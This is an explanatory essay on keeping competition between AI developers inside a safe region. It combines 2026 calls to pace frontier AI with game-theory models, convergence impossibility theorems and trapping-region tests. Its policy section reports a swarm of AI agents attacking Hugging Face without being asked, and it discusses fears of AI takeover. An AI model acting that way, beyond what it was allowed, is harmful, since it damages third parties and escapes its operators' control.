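# Keeping AI development inside a safe region instead of steering it to a chosen outcome

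## Two ways to govern a race between AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, investors and staff. Safety work takes time and computing power, so a company that does a lot of it may fall behind one that does little. Writers on AI policy call this competition a race and worry that each company will go faster than it would if it could trust the others to slow down.

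A government, or the companies acting together, can govern a race between AI developers with either of two aims. One is to choose the pattern of behaviour the competition should settle into, such as one where companies benefit from thorough testing, and to set incentives that lead them there. The other is to leave the final pattern open and make sure the companies never enter conditions in which a disaster becomes likely. Public debate seldom separates these aims. When people inside the leading companies began to ask for a slower race in 2026, several of their proposals mixed the two.

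### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By September the statement had 1,386.

The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need the option to slow development. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The signatories' one request is that the US government support an international project to build such tools, both technical and institutional, so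 that the world can "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI research is automated.

The signatories ask for tools to slow AI development but leave open when to use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement sets no speed or limit, and no signatory promises in it to slow down. Some of the personal comments beneath it go much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warns that the effort has to be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

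Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on 12 September. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought this impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

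Amodei's essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", but not to halt training.

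Amodei's follow-up from the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Meanwhile, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

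### An end state or a limit

Amodei's essays contain both aims. Since its founding, Anthropic has pursued what Amodei calls a race to the top. As he describes it in the November essay, candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. If the effect is strong enough, the industry settles into a pattern in which careful work benefits companies. This strategy aims for a particular end state, whereas pacing requires only that capabilities not get ahead of safety work, whatever pattern the competition takes.

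Other proposals combine the aims in sequence, using a limit first and working towards an end state later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to move computing power away from capabilities research, which uses 64 per cent of the total in their example. They estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more durable regime.

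Part of the confusion is that "pacing" has been defined in different ways. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, takes it to mean choosing how fast development proceeds, faster when security and resilience look good and slower when they do not, and complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice. For avoiding disaster, the useful quantity is the gap between capability and the level that safety work can support. Pacing then means holding capability to that level, while racing means developing at full speed.

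Someone also has to set the limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The objection applies both to setting a limit and to choosing an end state. It is probably stronger against choosing an end state, because whoever picks the final pattern of an industry also decides much of who prospers in it, but a badly drawn limit can also protect the leading company.

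### Two developers and a choice

To illustrate the difference, suppose two developers sell competing AI models, and each decides whether to do the safety work on its next model or skip it. A developer's strategy is its rule for making these choices. The numbers are invented, and each is the profit of the developer named on the left.

| | Rival does the safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
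| **Developer does the safety work** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer skips it** | 3 | 2 |

If both developers do the safety work, they earn 4 each because customers trust both. If only one does it, the other gets to market first and ends up with 3 after paying for accidents, while the careful developer earns nothing. If neither does it, they share the market, pay for accidents and earn 2 each.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no developer gains by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice. In one, both are careful, and a developer that switches lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. In the other, both are careless, and a developer that switches lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. Both prefer the careful equilibrium, but if they start in the careless one, neither has a reason to switch on its own.

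Now suppose many developers meet in random pairs. The state of the race is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment. Here it is a single number, *x*, the share of developers who skip safety work. The dynamics are the rule by which *x* changes. A standard choice is the replicator dynamics, a model from biology in which strategies that earn more than average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. Amodei's story about job candidates is an informal version of this model, with recruits in place of profits.

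Careful developers earn 4(1 − *x*) on average, and those who skip earn 3(1 − *x*) + 2*x*, which is 3 − *x*. Skipping is therefore ahead by 3*x* − 1, and the replicator dynamics give

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 1).

The last factor determines which way *x* moves. If fewer than a third of developers skip, skipping loses money and *x* falls towards zero. If more than a third skip, careful developers lose money and *x* rises towards one. The same incentives can therefore lead an industry to either extreme, depending on how many developers skip at the start.

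Suppose that serious harm begins once 40 per cent of developers skip safety work. A regulator might declare *x* ≤ 0.3 the safe region, the set of states it tries never to leave. The margin is the distance from the boundary at 0.3 to the onset of harm, which is 0.1. With the payoffs in the table, the share is already falling at 0.3, so it stays inside the region without intervention. Such a region is called a trapping region. A boundary at 0.35 would also be below the level where harm begins, but it would be useless because from 0.35 the share rises on its own.

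In this version the two aims coincide, because an industry that starts inside the safe region stays there and also ends with everyone careful. They no longer coincide if skipping against a careful rival earns 5 instead of 3. Skipping then earns more whatever the rival does, by 1 + *x* on average, and the only equilibrium is for everybody to skip. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to the real companies, none of which can slow down alone without hurting its own position.

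A regulator could respond with a fine of 2 on skipping, charged only while *x* is at or above 0.2. Above that level skipping now loses money, so *x* falls; below it the fine lapses and *x* rises again. As a result, *x* hovers around 0.2 indefinitely. This achieves the goal of keeping *x* below 0.3, but a fifth of developers still skip. Getting everyone to be careful would require keeping the fine in force even when hardly anyone was skipping.

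It matters which of these games the real companies are playing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge could do much to keep developers careful if skipping earns 3, because a developer who is confident that its rivals will be careful wants to be careful too. If skipping earns 5, that confidence doesn't change the developer's choice, and only the mechanisms help.

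### What an avoidance guarantee claims

An avoidance guarantee is a claim about a safe region, a set of bad states outside it, and a list of assumptions about how the competition can unfold. It holds if, for every starting point in the region and every course the competition might take under those assumptions, the state never enters the bad set, however long one waits. In symbols, with *K* for the safe region and *B* for the bad states:

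for all *x*(0) in *K*, all courses *x*(·) that the assumptions allow, and all *t* ≥ 0: *x*(*t*) is not in *B*.

This definition sets no condition on where the state ends up, so meeting it does not show that an industry converges on careful behaviour. Proving convergence does not show that the industry avoids disaster either, because it may pass through the bad states on the way. For example, an industry that starts with 90 per cent of developers skipping and reforms itself completely still spends time with more than 40 per cent skipping.

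The guarantee must also hold for every course that meets its assumptions, so a single such course that reaches the bad set refutes it. Weakening the assumptions therefore makes a guarantee more useful, because it then covers more courses. The fine in the example works for any gradual adjustment in which the less profitable strategy loses ground, however quickly developers imitate one another, and does not depend on the exact replicator equation.

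The guarantee depends on developers changing strategy gradually, on the regulator knowing *x*, and on the payoffs staying the same. If many developers change strategy in the same week, *x* can jump from 0.19 to 0.5 before anyone pays a fine. If more capable models raise the prize for skipping against a careful rival from 5 to 8, skipping leads by 4 − 2*x*. A fine of 2 then no longer cancels the lead at any share below one, and *x* keeps rising past 0.3 and 0.4. The proof is still valid, but the payoffs it assumes no longer match the industry's.

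*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which disaster is impossible as long as the most capable system stays at or below a threshold that rises steadily as safety work advances. In this model, a proposed speed limit keeps a race inside the safe region only if the limit is no higher than the speed of safety work. A higher limit only delays crossing the threshold. Nobody can tell whether a wait of 14 or 90 days is enough without an estimate of how fast safety work is moving.

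Häggström (2026) makes a harsher version of this complaint in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, which compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 km/h to 50 does not remove the danger if the driver has no idea where the edge is, and Häggström thinks the slowdown actually on offer is more like 90 to 85. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because safety work can move the edge. Amodei's case for pacing rests on this, arguing that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But Häggström is right that without some knowledge of where the bad states begin, slowing down adds time but does not guarantee safety. The starting point is also uncertain. Amodei estimated that in September 2026 the industry was perhaps six to twelve months from agents that could do catastrophic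 damage, so the safety margin is thin or may not exist.

### Tolerable windows in climate policy

Climate researchers used the same idea in the 1990s. Economists had mostly looked for the single emission path that best balanced the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change instead began with the outcomes it considered intolerable, chiefly warming of more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level or faster than 0.2°C per decade. It then asked which emission paths would avoid them without cuts too steep for the economy to bear. The council set the temperature ceiling half a degree above the warmest period of recent geological history, so the ceiling rested as much on a judgement about what people and ecosystems could tolerate as on a calculation. Gerhard Petschel-Held, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and colleagues worked out the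 mathematics in 1999 under the name "tolerable windows approach". The method yields a set of acceptable paths and leaves the choice among them to politics. It also has to establish less than a guarantee for a race between AI developers would. The climate researchers needed to know whether at least one acceptable path existed, assuming governments could then agree to follow it. Rival AI developers follow no common path, so a guarantee has to cover every course their rivalry might take.

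## Why the end point of a competition is hard to predict

If we could predict where a race between AI developers will end, we would not need a guarantee that covers every course it might take. Game theorists have found many games in which players who keep adjusting to one another never reach a Nash equilibrium, so the usual forecast in economics, which assumes they eventually will, can be wrong. The reasons differ from game to game, and only some apply to AI companies.

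### Adjusting without knowing a rival's payoffs

An AI company can see what its rivals release, but has only a rough idea of what they earn from it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule for adjusting one's strategy uncoupled if it uses everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not other players' payoffs. They proved that no smooth uncoupled rule leads reliably to equilibrium in every game, even when the games are limited to those with only one equilibrium. Earlier results of this type, starting with Lloyd Shapley's in 1964, assumed that players respond in ways that roughly improve their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that, even without this assumption, a smooth rule that ignores other players' payoffs can't guarantee that play reaches equilibrium in every game.

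One of their examples has three players with two strategies each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player 3 gets a payoff of 1 for differing from player 1 in one way and *a*, a number close to 1, for differing in the other. In equilibrium all three players randomise, which a player does only if both its strategies have the same expected payoff. Player 3's expected payoffs are equal only if player 1 chooses its first strategy with probability *a*/(1 + *a*). Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on a number that only player 3 knows.

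Player 1's equilibrium position is 0.5 if *a* is 1 and about 0.524 if *a* is 1.1, while the other two players' is 0.5 in both games. When those two are at 0.5, a rule that finds every equilibrium must not move player 1 from 0.5 in the first game or from 0.524 in the second. But player 1 has the same information in both games, so the rule must not move it from either point in either game, and by the same argument from any point nearby. If player 1 is pushed slightly away from equilibrium while the others stay at 0.5, its rule therefore won't move it back, and the same is true for each of the other two. This means that the matrix describing how the players respond near equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. They therefore can't all have negative real parts, which the kind of stability Hart and Mas-Colell require would need.

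The theorem has exceptions. Uncoupled rules converge in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, in which a single quantity rises whenever either player improves its own payoff. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) also showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds almost surely reach an equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice, if the game has one.

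### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Play can also fail to settle in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players who played it repeatedly, each shifting towards the moves that had earned it more than its average. This amounts to the replicator dynamics with a separate equation for each player. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. In the zero-sum version, a tie adds a small amount to one player's score and subtracts the same amount from the other's.

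When a tie was worth nothing, the players' habits circled the equilibrium in regular orbits without approaching it. Sato and colleagues report measurements for five starting points. Three of them led to chaos when a tie was worth 0.25, and four did when it was worth 0.5. In a chaotic system, a small difference between starting points grows exponentially, so a long forecast would need impossibly exact measurements. Regular and chaotic orbits also lie so close together that nobody can tell beforehand which kind a given starting point will produce. Each player's average payoff over time still equals its equilibrium payoff, so an analyst who looked only at averages could mistake chaos for equilibrium.

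People do not settle in this game either. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports persistent cycles in groups of laboratory subjects. Adding players probably makes settling less likely. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies games with many possible actions and randomly drawn payoffs, and finds that the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. But an industry's payoffs are not random draws, and rock-paper-scissors is a special case because every move has a counter-move.

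### A game that defeats every steady rule

In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues found a game in which no rule for updating strategies converges to the Nash equilibria, even if the rule uses every player's payoffs. Their result covers all rules that don't involve chance, sudden jumps or memory of past play.

Milionis and colleagues first had to decide what convergence means. In two dimensions, a path ends up at a point, on a cycle, or on something that combines the two. In three or more dimensions it can be chaotic, and mathematicians needed decades to find a notion of cycling broad enough to cover every case. In the 1970s they found chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if one can return to it by repeatedly following the dynamics for a while and then making a jump, however small the jumps have to be. Milionis and colleagues compare the jumps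 to an adversary who manipulates a computer's rounding errors to make a path look like a cycle.

In the first industry of the previous section, where skipping safety work spreads if its share is above one third and dies out if it is below, the only chain recurrent states are 0, one third and 1. A share of 0.2, for example, is not chain recurrent because the share falls from there and very small jumps cannot bring it back. In rock-paper-scissors, every state is chain recurrent, which follows from a theorem in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022).

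The mathematician Charles Conley proved that every such system approaches its chain recurrent states, and that a quantity called a Lyapunov function falls steadily along the way, like the height of a ball rolling downhill. Milionis and colleagues say that a rule converges if its chain recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria. Otherwise play may cycle, come to rest somewhere else, or leave an equilibrium after a few small errors.

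Their game comes from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. In the top row, for example, the column player earns 1 from either column 1 or column 3, and the row player has no reason to leave row 1 in either case. Every mixture of those two columns is therefore also an equilibrium, so a line of equilibria joins the two cells. Similar lines join the other equilibrium cells, and the six lines form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of all the ways the two players can randomise.

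The proof depends on the hole in the middle of this loop. If a rule did converge, then after enough time it would have carried every starting point into a thin tube around the loop. The space of strategies has no holes, so it contains a disc stretched across the loop like the skin of a drum. The rule moves points continuously, so it would carry the whole disc into the tube without tearing it, while the rim stayed on the loop. That is impossible because a disc with that rim has to cross the hole, which lies outside the tube. Milionis and colleagues make the argument rigorous with the Conley index, an algebraic record of the holes in a region that the dynamics flow into. The index of the loop differs from that of the whole space, so some starting points never reach the loop.

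The theorem concerns convergence that survives small errors. The published version of *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) discusses a rule under which play inside such a disc always drifts in one direction and stops at an equilibrium on the rim. But on one side of the rim, a tiny error sends play all the way across the disc, so companies that never carry out a strategy exactly could not count on staying at an equilibrium there.

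Allowing approximate equilibria does not make the end point predictable. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Milionis and colleagues counted any state as an approximate equilibrium if neither player could gain more than a small amount, the tolerance, by switching. Including these states thickens the loop into a band, whose hole stays open up to a tolerance of about 0.09 and closes somewhere before 0.12. The result then also holds for nearby games, even if all 18 payoffs change slightly. However, it concerns a demanding standard for a rule, that the approximate equilibria be the only chain recurrent states.

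For exact equilibria, the theorem requires a degenerate game, meaning one with ties between payoffs that almost any small change would break. Without such ties, the equilibria are isolated points, and Milionis and colleagues give a rule that reaches one by choosing it in advance and moving straight toward it. But the players would have to know that equilibrium beforehand, and nobody has a fast method for finding one in general. The theorem also doesn't cover random rules. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.

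The obstacle is harder to dismiss as a product of ties when players choose amounts instead of picking from a short list. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) built a zero-sum game in which each player sets three numbers between 0 and 1. Its local equilibria, where no small change improves a player's payoff to a first approximation, again include a six-sided loop. For approximate equilibria, the obstacle survives small changes to the payoffs. A company deciding how much to spend on safety is also choosing an amount, though its game need not contain a loop. As before, the result does not cover rules that use chance, make sudden jumps or aim at one selected equilibrium.

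The straight-line rule has a different weakness: its steps are probably hard to compute. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) ask whether players could compute each step of a convergent rule quickly, even if they needed an enormous number of steps. One step of the straight-line rule shows which line the chosen equilibrium lies on, and finding an equilibrium on a known line is easy. Anyone who could compute the step quickly could therefore find the equilibrium quickly in every game, which computer scientists consider unlikely. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has this weakness. They also show why this may be hard to prove: someone could learn the answers to a great many questions about a convergent rule's individual steps without learning where any equilibrium is.

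### Computing where play ends up

Some of the same researchers want to replace equilibrium with a different forecast, the sink equilibrium. It is defined on a diagram with a dot for every combination of definite choices, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever a single player can make that change without ending up worse off. A sink equilibrium is a group of dots that no arrow leaves and in which each dot can be reached from every other by following the arrows. It may be a single dot, as when both developers do their safety work in the first game of the previous section, or a large group through which play keeps circulating.

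Biggar and Shames proved that every long-run outcome of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, and conjectured that outcomes and sink equilibria match one to one. In *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved a version of this conjecture, but also found a condition under which the two do match in two-player games. Following the arrows is therefore useful for predicting the long-run outcome, but sometimes leads to a wrong prediction.

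In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) compute how likely play is to end in each sink. They add a little noise to the replicator dynamics and, for play that starts from definite choices, make the probability of each change proportional to the gain from it. When one developer in that first game is careful and the other skips, the careful one would gain 2 by skipping and the careless one would gain 1 by taking care, so play has a two-in-three chance of ending with both skipping. If skipping against a careful rival earned 3.5 instead of 3, the careless developer would gain only 0.5 by taking care, and the chance of both ending up skipping would rise to four in five.

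Predicting where a competition will end requires the players' actual payoffs, not just the order in which they rank the outcomes. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) constructs a three-player game in which no player can gain by leaving a certain group of strategy combinations, yet play that starts close to the group drifts away from it. An analyst who knew how every company ranks the outcomes could therefore still predict the wrong one.

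### What remains unknown in an AI race

Chaos cannot arise in the replicator model of the previous section, because whether *x*, the share who skip, rises or falls depends only on its current value. To turn back, *x* would have to pass through values at which it always moves the other way. It therefore keeps moving in one direction and settles, whatever the payoffs are.

This argument assumes gradual change. If companies revise their strategies in large steps, the share can overshoot an equilibrium and in some cases change chaotically, even though it is a single number. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos among players who learn in fixed steps, even though their interests are closely aligned. During this chaos, the players also earn less on average than they would in equilibrium. Companies that reconsider their safety budgets once per model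 generation may be closer to this case than to smooth adjustment. A model with more strategies, or with separate equations for companies, customers and regulators, could also have cycles or chaos.

Even on a line, the end point is hard to predict without knowing the payoffs accurately. Let *s* be what a developer earns by skipping safety work against a careful rival. In the first version of the game, *s* was 3. For *s* between 3 and 4, skipping takes over if the share of developers who skip starts above (4 − *s*)/(6 − *s*), and dies out if it starts below. This threshold is one third when *s* is 3 but one fifth when *s* is 3.5. Suppose a quarter of developers skip. An analyst who estimates *s* at 3 will predict that every developer ends up careful, but if *s* is really 3.5, every developer ends up skipping. The analyst also has to know the starting share, and *s* may change along the way.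 If skipping is dying out and *s* rises from 3 to 3.5 while the share is still above one fifth, skipping will start to spread again.

Chaos makes it hopeless to choose an end point, but it can also undermine the alternative of keeping play inside a safe region. Abbadi and colleagues proved that if the arrows connect every combination of choices with every other, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, a broad class of learning rules has no attractor smaller than the whole space. Small errors can then carry play across any boundary inside that space, unless a regulator changes the payoffs to prevent it.

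The case for safe regions assumes that payoffs are uncertain but stay within known limits. The earlier fine of 2, charged whenever at least a fifth of developers skip, is an example. Without the fine, the payoff from skipping exceeds the payoff from being careful by (*s* − 4)(1 − *x*) + 2*x*, which is less than 2 whenever *s* is below 6 and the share skipping, *x*, is below one. With the fine, an industry that starts with fewer than 30 per cent skipping therefore never gets past 30 per cent. Depending on *s* and the starting share, everyone may end up careful or the share skipping may hover around a fifth, but the regulator doesn't need to predict which. The regulator does need to know that *s* will stay below 6, which may be hard to establish for a technology whose developers expect it to speed up its own progress.

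## The condition that keeps a system inside a region

When the state of the race is a single number, the share of developers who skip safety work, an industry stays inside the safe region as long as that share falls whenever it reaches the boundary. When several companies each have their own strategy, the boundary is a surface rather than a point, and their combined strategies have to move inwards everywhere on it. *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions* (Czechowski and Oliehoek, 2023) turns this condition into a test for computer programs that learn by adjusting to one another. The test is meant to guarantee that the programs stay inside the region even if they never reach an equilibrium.

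### Checking only the boundary

The test applies to players who adjust in steps. Let *x* be the list of everyone's current strategies and *F*(*x*) the direction and speed in which the players adjust them. After one step the strategies are

*x* + *γF*(*x*),

where *γ* is the step size. Czechowski and Oliehoek define a trapping region as a closed, bounded set from which every step ends in the set's interior. Play that starts in such a region never leaves it. If the region is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must contain a point where *F* is zero and the players stop adjusting. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but play need not approach that point.

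If steps are small, it is enough to test the boundary of a region instead of every point in it, which would take far too long. Inside a bounded region, strategies move at a speed of at most *M*, so one step covers at most *γM*. Players can therefore leave only from within that distance of the boundary. If they move inwards everywhere on the boundary, and *F* has no sudden jumps, they also move inwards in a thin layer next to it. Once *γM* is smaller than the thickness of this layer, players cannot leave the region.

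The simplest region is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each strategy. Each limit is one face of the box. A strategy must be rising at its lower limit and falling at its upper limit, for every combination of the other strategies that the box allows.

For a box, one can also calculate how small the steps must be. Let *m* be the slowest speed at which any strategy moves inwards from its own limit. Let *L* be a ceiling on how much *F* changes per unit of distance, known as a Lipschitz constant. A speed of at least *m* cannot drop to zero within a distance of *m*/*L*, so the layer is at least that thick. The box therefore traps play if

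*γ* < *m* / (*LM*).

The version for continuous change is much older. The mathematician Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system stays in a region exactly when it never moves outwards at the boundary, and others rediscovered the result several times (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019, *Control Barrier Functions*). Nagumo's condition lets the system move along the boundary, whereas a trapping region requires it to move strictly inwards there, which leaves some room for error.

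### Two firms that never stop producing

Czechowski and Oliehoek apply the test to a standard model of competition from 1838, in which firms choose how much to produce. Firm 1 makes *x*₁ units and sells them at a price of 1 − *x*₁ − 0.2*x*₂. Firm 2 makes *x*₂ units and sells them at 1 − *x*₂ − 0.1*x*₁. Each unit costs 0.5 to make. A firm raises its output when a little more would add to its profit, and lowers it when a little less would, which gives the adjustment rules

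firm 1: 0.5 − 2*x*₁ − 0.2*x*₂

firm 2: 0.5 − 2*x*₂ − 0.1*x*₁.

The proposed box keeps firm 1's output between 0.15 and 0.3 and firm 2's between 0.1 and 0.3. On each side of the box, the condition comes closest to failing when the rival's output is at one end of its range.

| Side of the box | Adjustment of the firm at its limit | Worst case | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = 0.15 | 0.2 − 0.2*x*₂ | *x*₂ = 0.3 | +0.14 |
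| *x*₁ = 0.3 | −0.1 − 0.2*x*₂ | *x*₂ = 0.1 | −0.12 |
| *x*₂ = 0.1 | 0.3 − 0.1*x*₁ | *x*₁ = 0.3 | +0.27 |
| *x*₂ = 0.3 | −0.1 − 0.1*x*₁ | *x*₁ = 0.15 | −0.115 |

Both firms increase output at their lower limits and reduce it at their upper limits. If they start in the box and take small enough steps, neither firm's output ever falls to zero. The calculation did not require finding the equilibrium, which is at about 0.226 for firm 1 and 0.239 for firm 2.

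The slowest inward speed is 0.115, and the top speed in the box is 0.285. With Czechowski and Oliehoek's value of 4.3 for *L*, the formula allows steps of up to about 0.094. They report a stricter limit of 0.0025. Direct calculation shows that the system stays in the box at any step size up to about 0.70. At 0.8, firm 2, starting from 0.1 while firm 1 is at 0.15, jumps to 0.328, above the top of the box. The formula's limit is safe but can be several times stricter than necessary, and a company that revises its plans once a year might exceed it without being in any danger of leaving the box.

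### Checking many points

The worst cases above are easy to find because the adjustment rules are linear. For more complicated rules, Czechowski and Oliehoek offer two algorithms. The rigorous one starts at the centre of a face. If the strategy moves outwards or stands still there, the box fails. If it moves inwards faster than *L* times half the face's diameter, it must move inwards everywhere on the face, so the whole face passes. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the face in half and repeats the test on each piece.

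For example, on the side where firm 1 produces 0.15, firm 1's adjustment at the centre is 0.16. The side is 0.2 long and *L* is 4.3, so the adjustment would have to exceed 0.43 for the side to pass. Halving the side twice gives four pieces, and the adjustment at the centre of each has to exceed only 0.1075. Those adjustments range from 0.145 to 0.175, so the side passes. The algorithm always finishes if the box is a trapping region, but it may run forever if play moves exactly along the boundary at some point.

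The other algorithm samples points on each face and is for cases where no formula for *F* is known. Czechowski and Oliehoek tried it on simulated traffic at four junctions, each 200 metres from its two neighbours. Each junction divides a 60-second cycle between its two directions and learns which division keeps its own queues shortest. Such a junction might give one direction almost no time. Czechowski and Oliehoek wanted every direction to get at least 20 seconds of green, so their box allows each junction's first direction between 20 and 40 seconds. The box has eight faces, and they tested 125 points on each. At all 1,000 points, the junction whose green time was at its limit moved that time back inside the allowed range.

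The test took about half an hour on 32 processors. Simulating 500 steps of learning took about eight hours for each starting point, and adding processors would not speed it up because each step depends on the one before. The test used about as much total processor time as simulating two paths, but two paths provide little information about other starting points or about what happens after step 500.

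Samples also leave gaps. If the grid reaches the edges of a face, its points are 5 seconds apart, and some places on the face are more than 4 seconds from the nearest one. Czechowski and Oliehoek prove that sampling is enough if *F* changes too slowly to reverse direction over such a distance. They had a simulator but no formula for *F*, so they could not show that this holds for the traffic. Their result is good evidence, but not proof, that the junctions stay in the box.

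### Two learners that circle their equilibrium

Czechowski and Oliehoek give an example of play that never settles, in which two learners each adjust one number. The first adjusts *ψ* to reduce *ψ*⁴ + *εψθ*, and the second adjusts *θ* to reduce *θ*⁴ − *εψθ*. The fourth powers draw both numbers towards zero, while whatever one learner gains from the *εψθ* terms, the other loses. The example imitates a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Both numbers are zero at the only equilibrium, but learners that start close to it drift away and end up circling it.

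A square around the equilibrium can still trap the learners. Suppose both numbers can range from −*a* to *a*. When *ψ* is −*a*, the first learner's adjustment is 4*a*³ − *εθ*, which is positive for every permitted *θ* if *ε* is less than 4*a*². The other sides give the same condition. For *a* = 0.1, the square should therefore trap the learners when *ε* is below 0.04. The rigorous algorithm accepted the square at *ε* = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and rejected it at 0.05. It also accepted the square at 0.04, where the adjustment is zero at the corners and the square is not strictly a trapping region. It allowed a step size of 10⁻¹⁷ there, which looks like a rounding error.

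The circling comes entirely from the finite steps. If the learners adjust continuously, half their squared distance from the equilibrium changes at the rate

*ψ*(−4*ψ*³ − *εθ*) + *θ*(−4*θ*³ + *εψ*) = −4(*ψ*⁴ + *θ*⁴).

The terms with *ε* cancel, and the rest is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the learners converge from any starting point. With finite steps, the same terms move them at right angles to the line from the equilibrium, and a straight step along the edge of a circle ends slightly outside it. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the squared distance by about 1 + *ε*²*γ*². (Czechowski and Oliehoek's proof has 1 + *εγ*, a slip that does not affect their conclusion.)

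The cycle is also tiny, with a radius of roughly *ε*√(*γ*/6). At that distance, the outward drift and the pull towards zero balance over a full turn. With *ε* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.00046, the largest step that Czechowski and Oliehoek report as safe for the square with *a* = 0.2, the learners circle less than 0.001 from the equilibrium, inside a square that extends 0.2 to each side. For practical purposes they have converged, so the example provides little evidence about how trapping regions perform when learners don't converge.

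### Games in which no strategy dies out

Populations of competing species may fluctuate forever, so biologists needed a guarantee that holds even when play never settles. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1987), in *Permanence for replicator equations*, point out that it can be impossibly hard to determine exactly what such a system does in the long run, yet easy to show that it ends up in some bounded set. They call the replicator dynamics permanent if there is a closed set of states, all with every strategy present, such that play starting with every strategy present eventually enters the set and stays there. Rare, small shocks then cannot wipe out any strategy.

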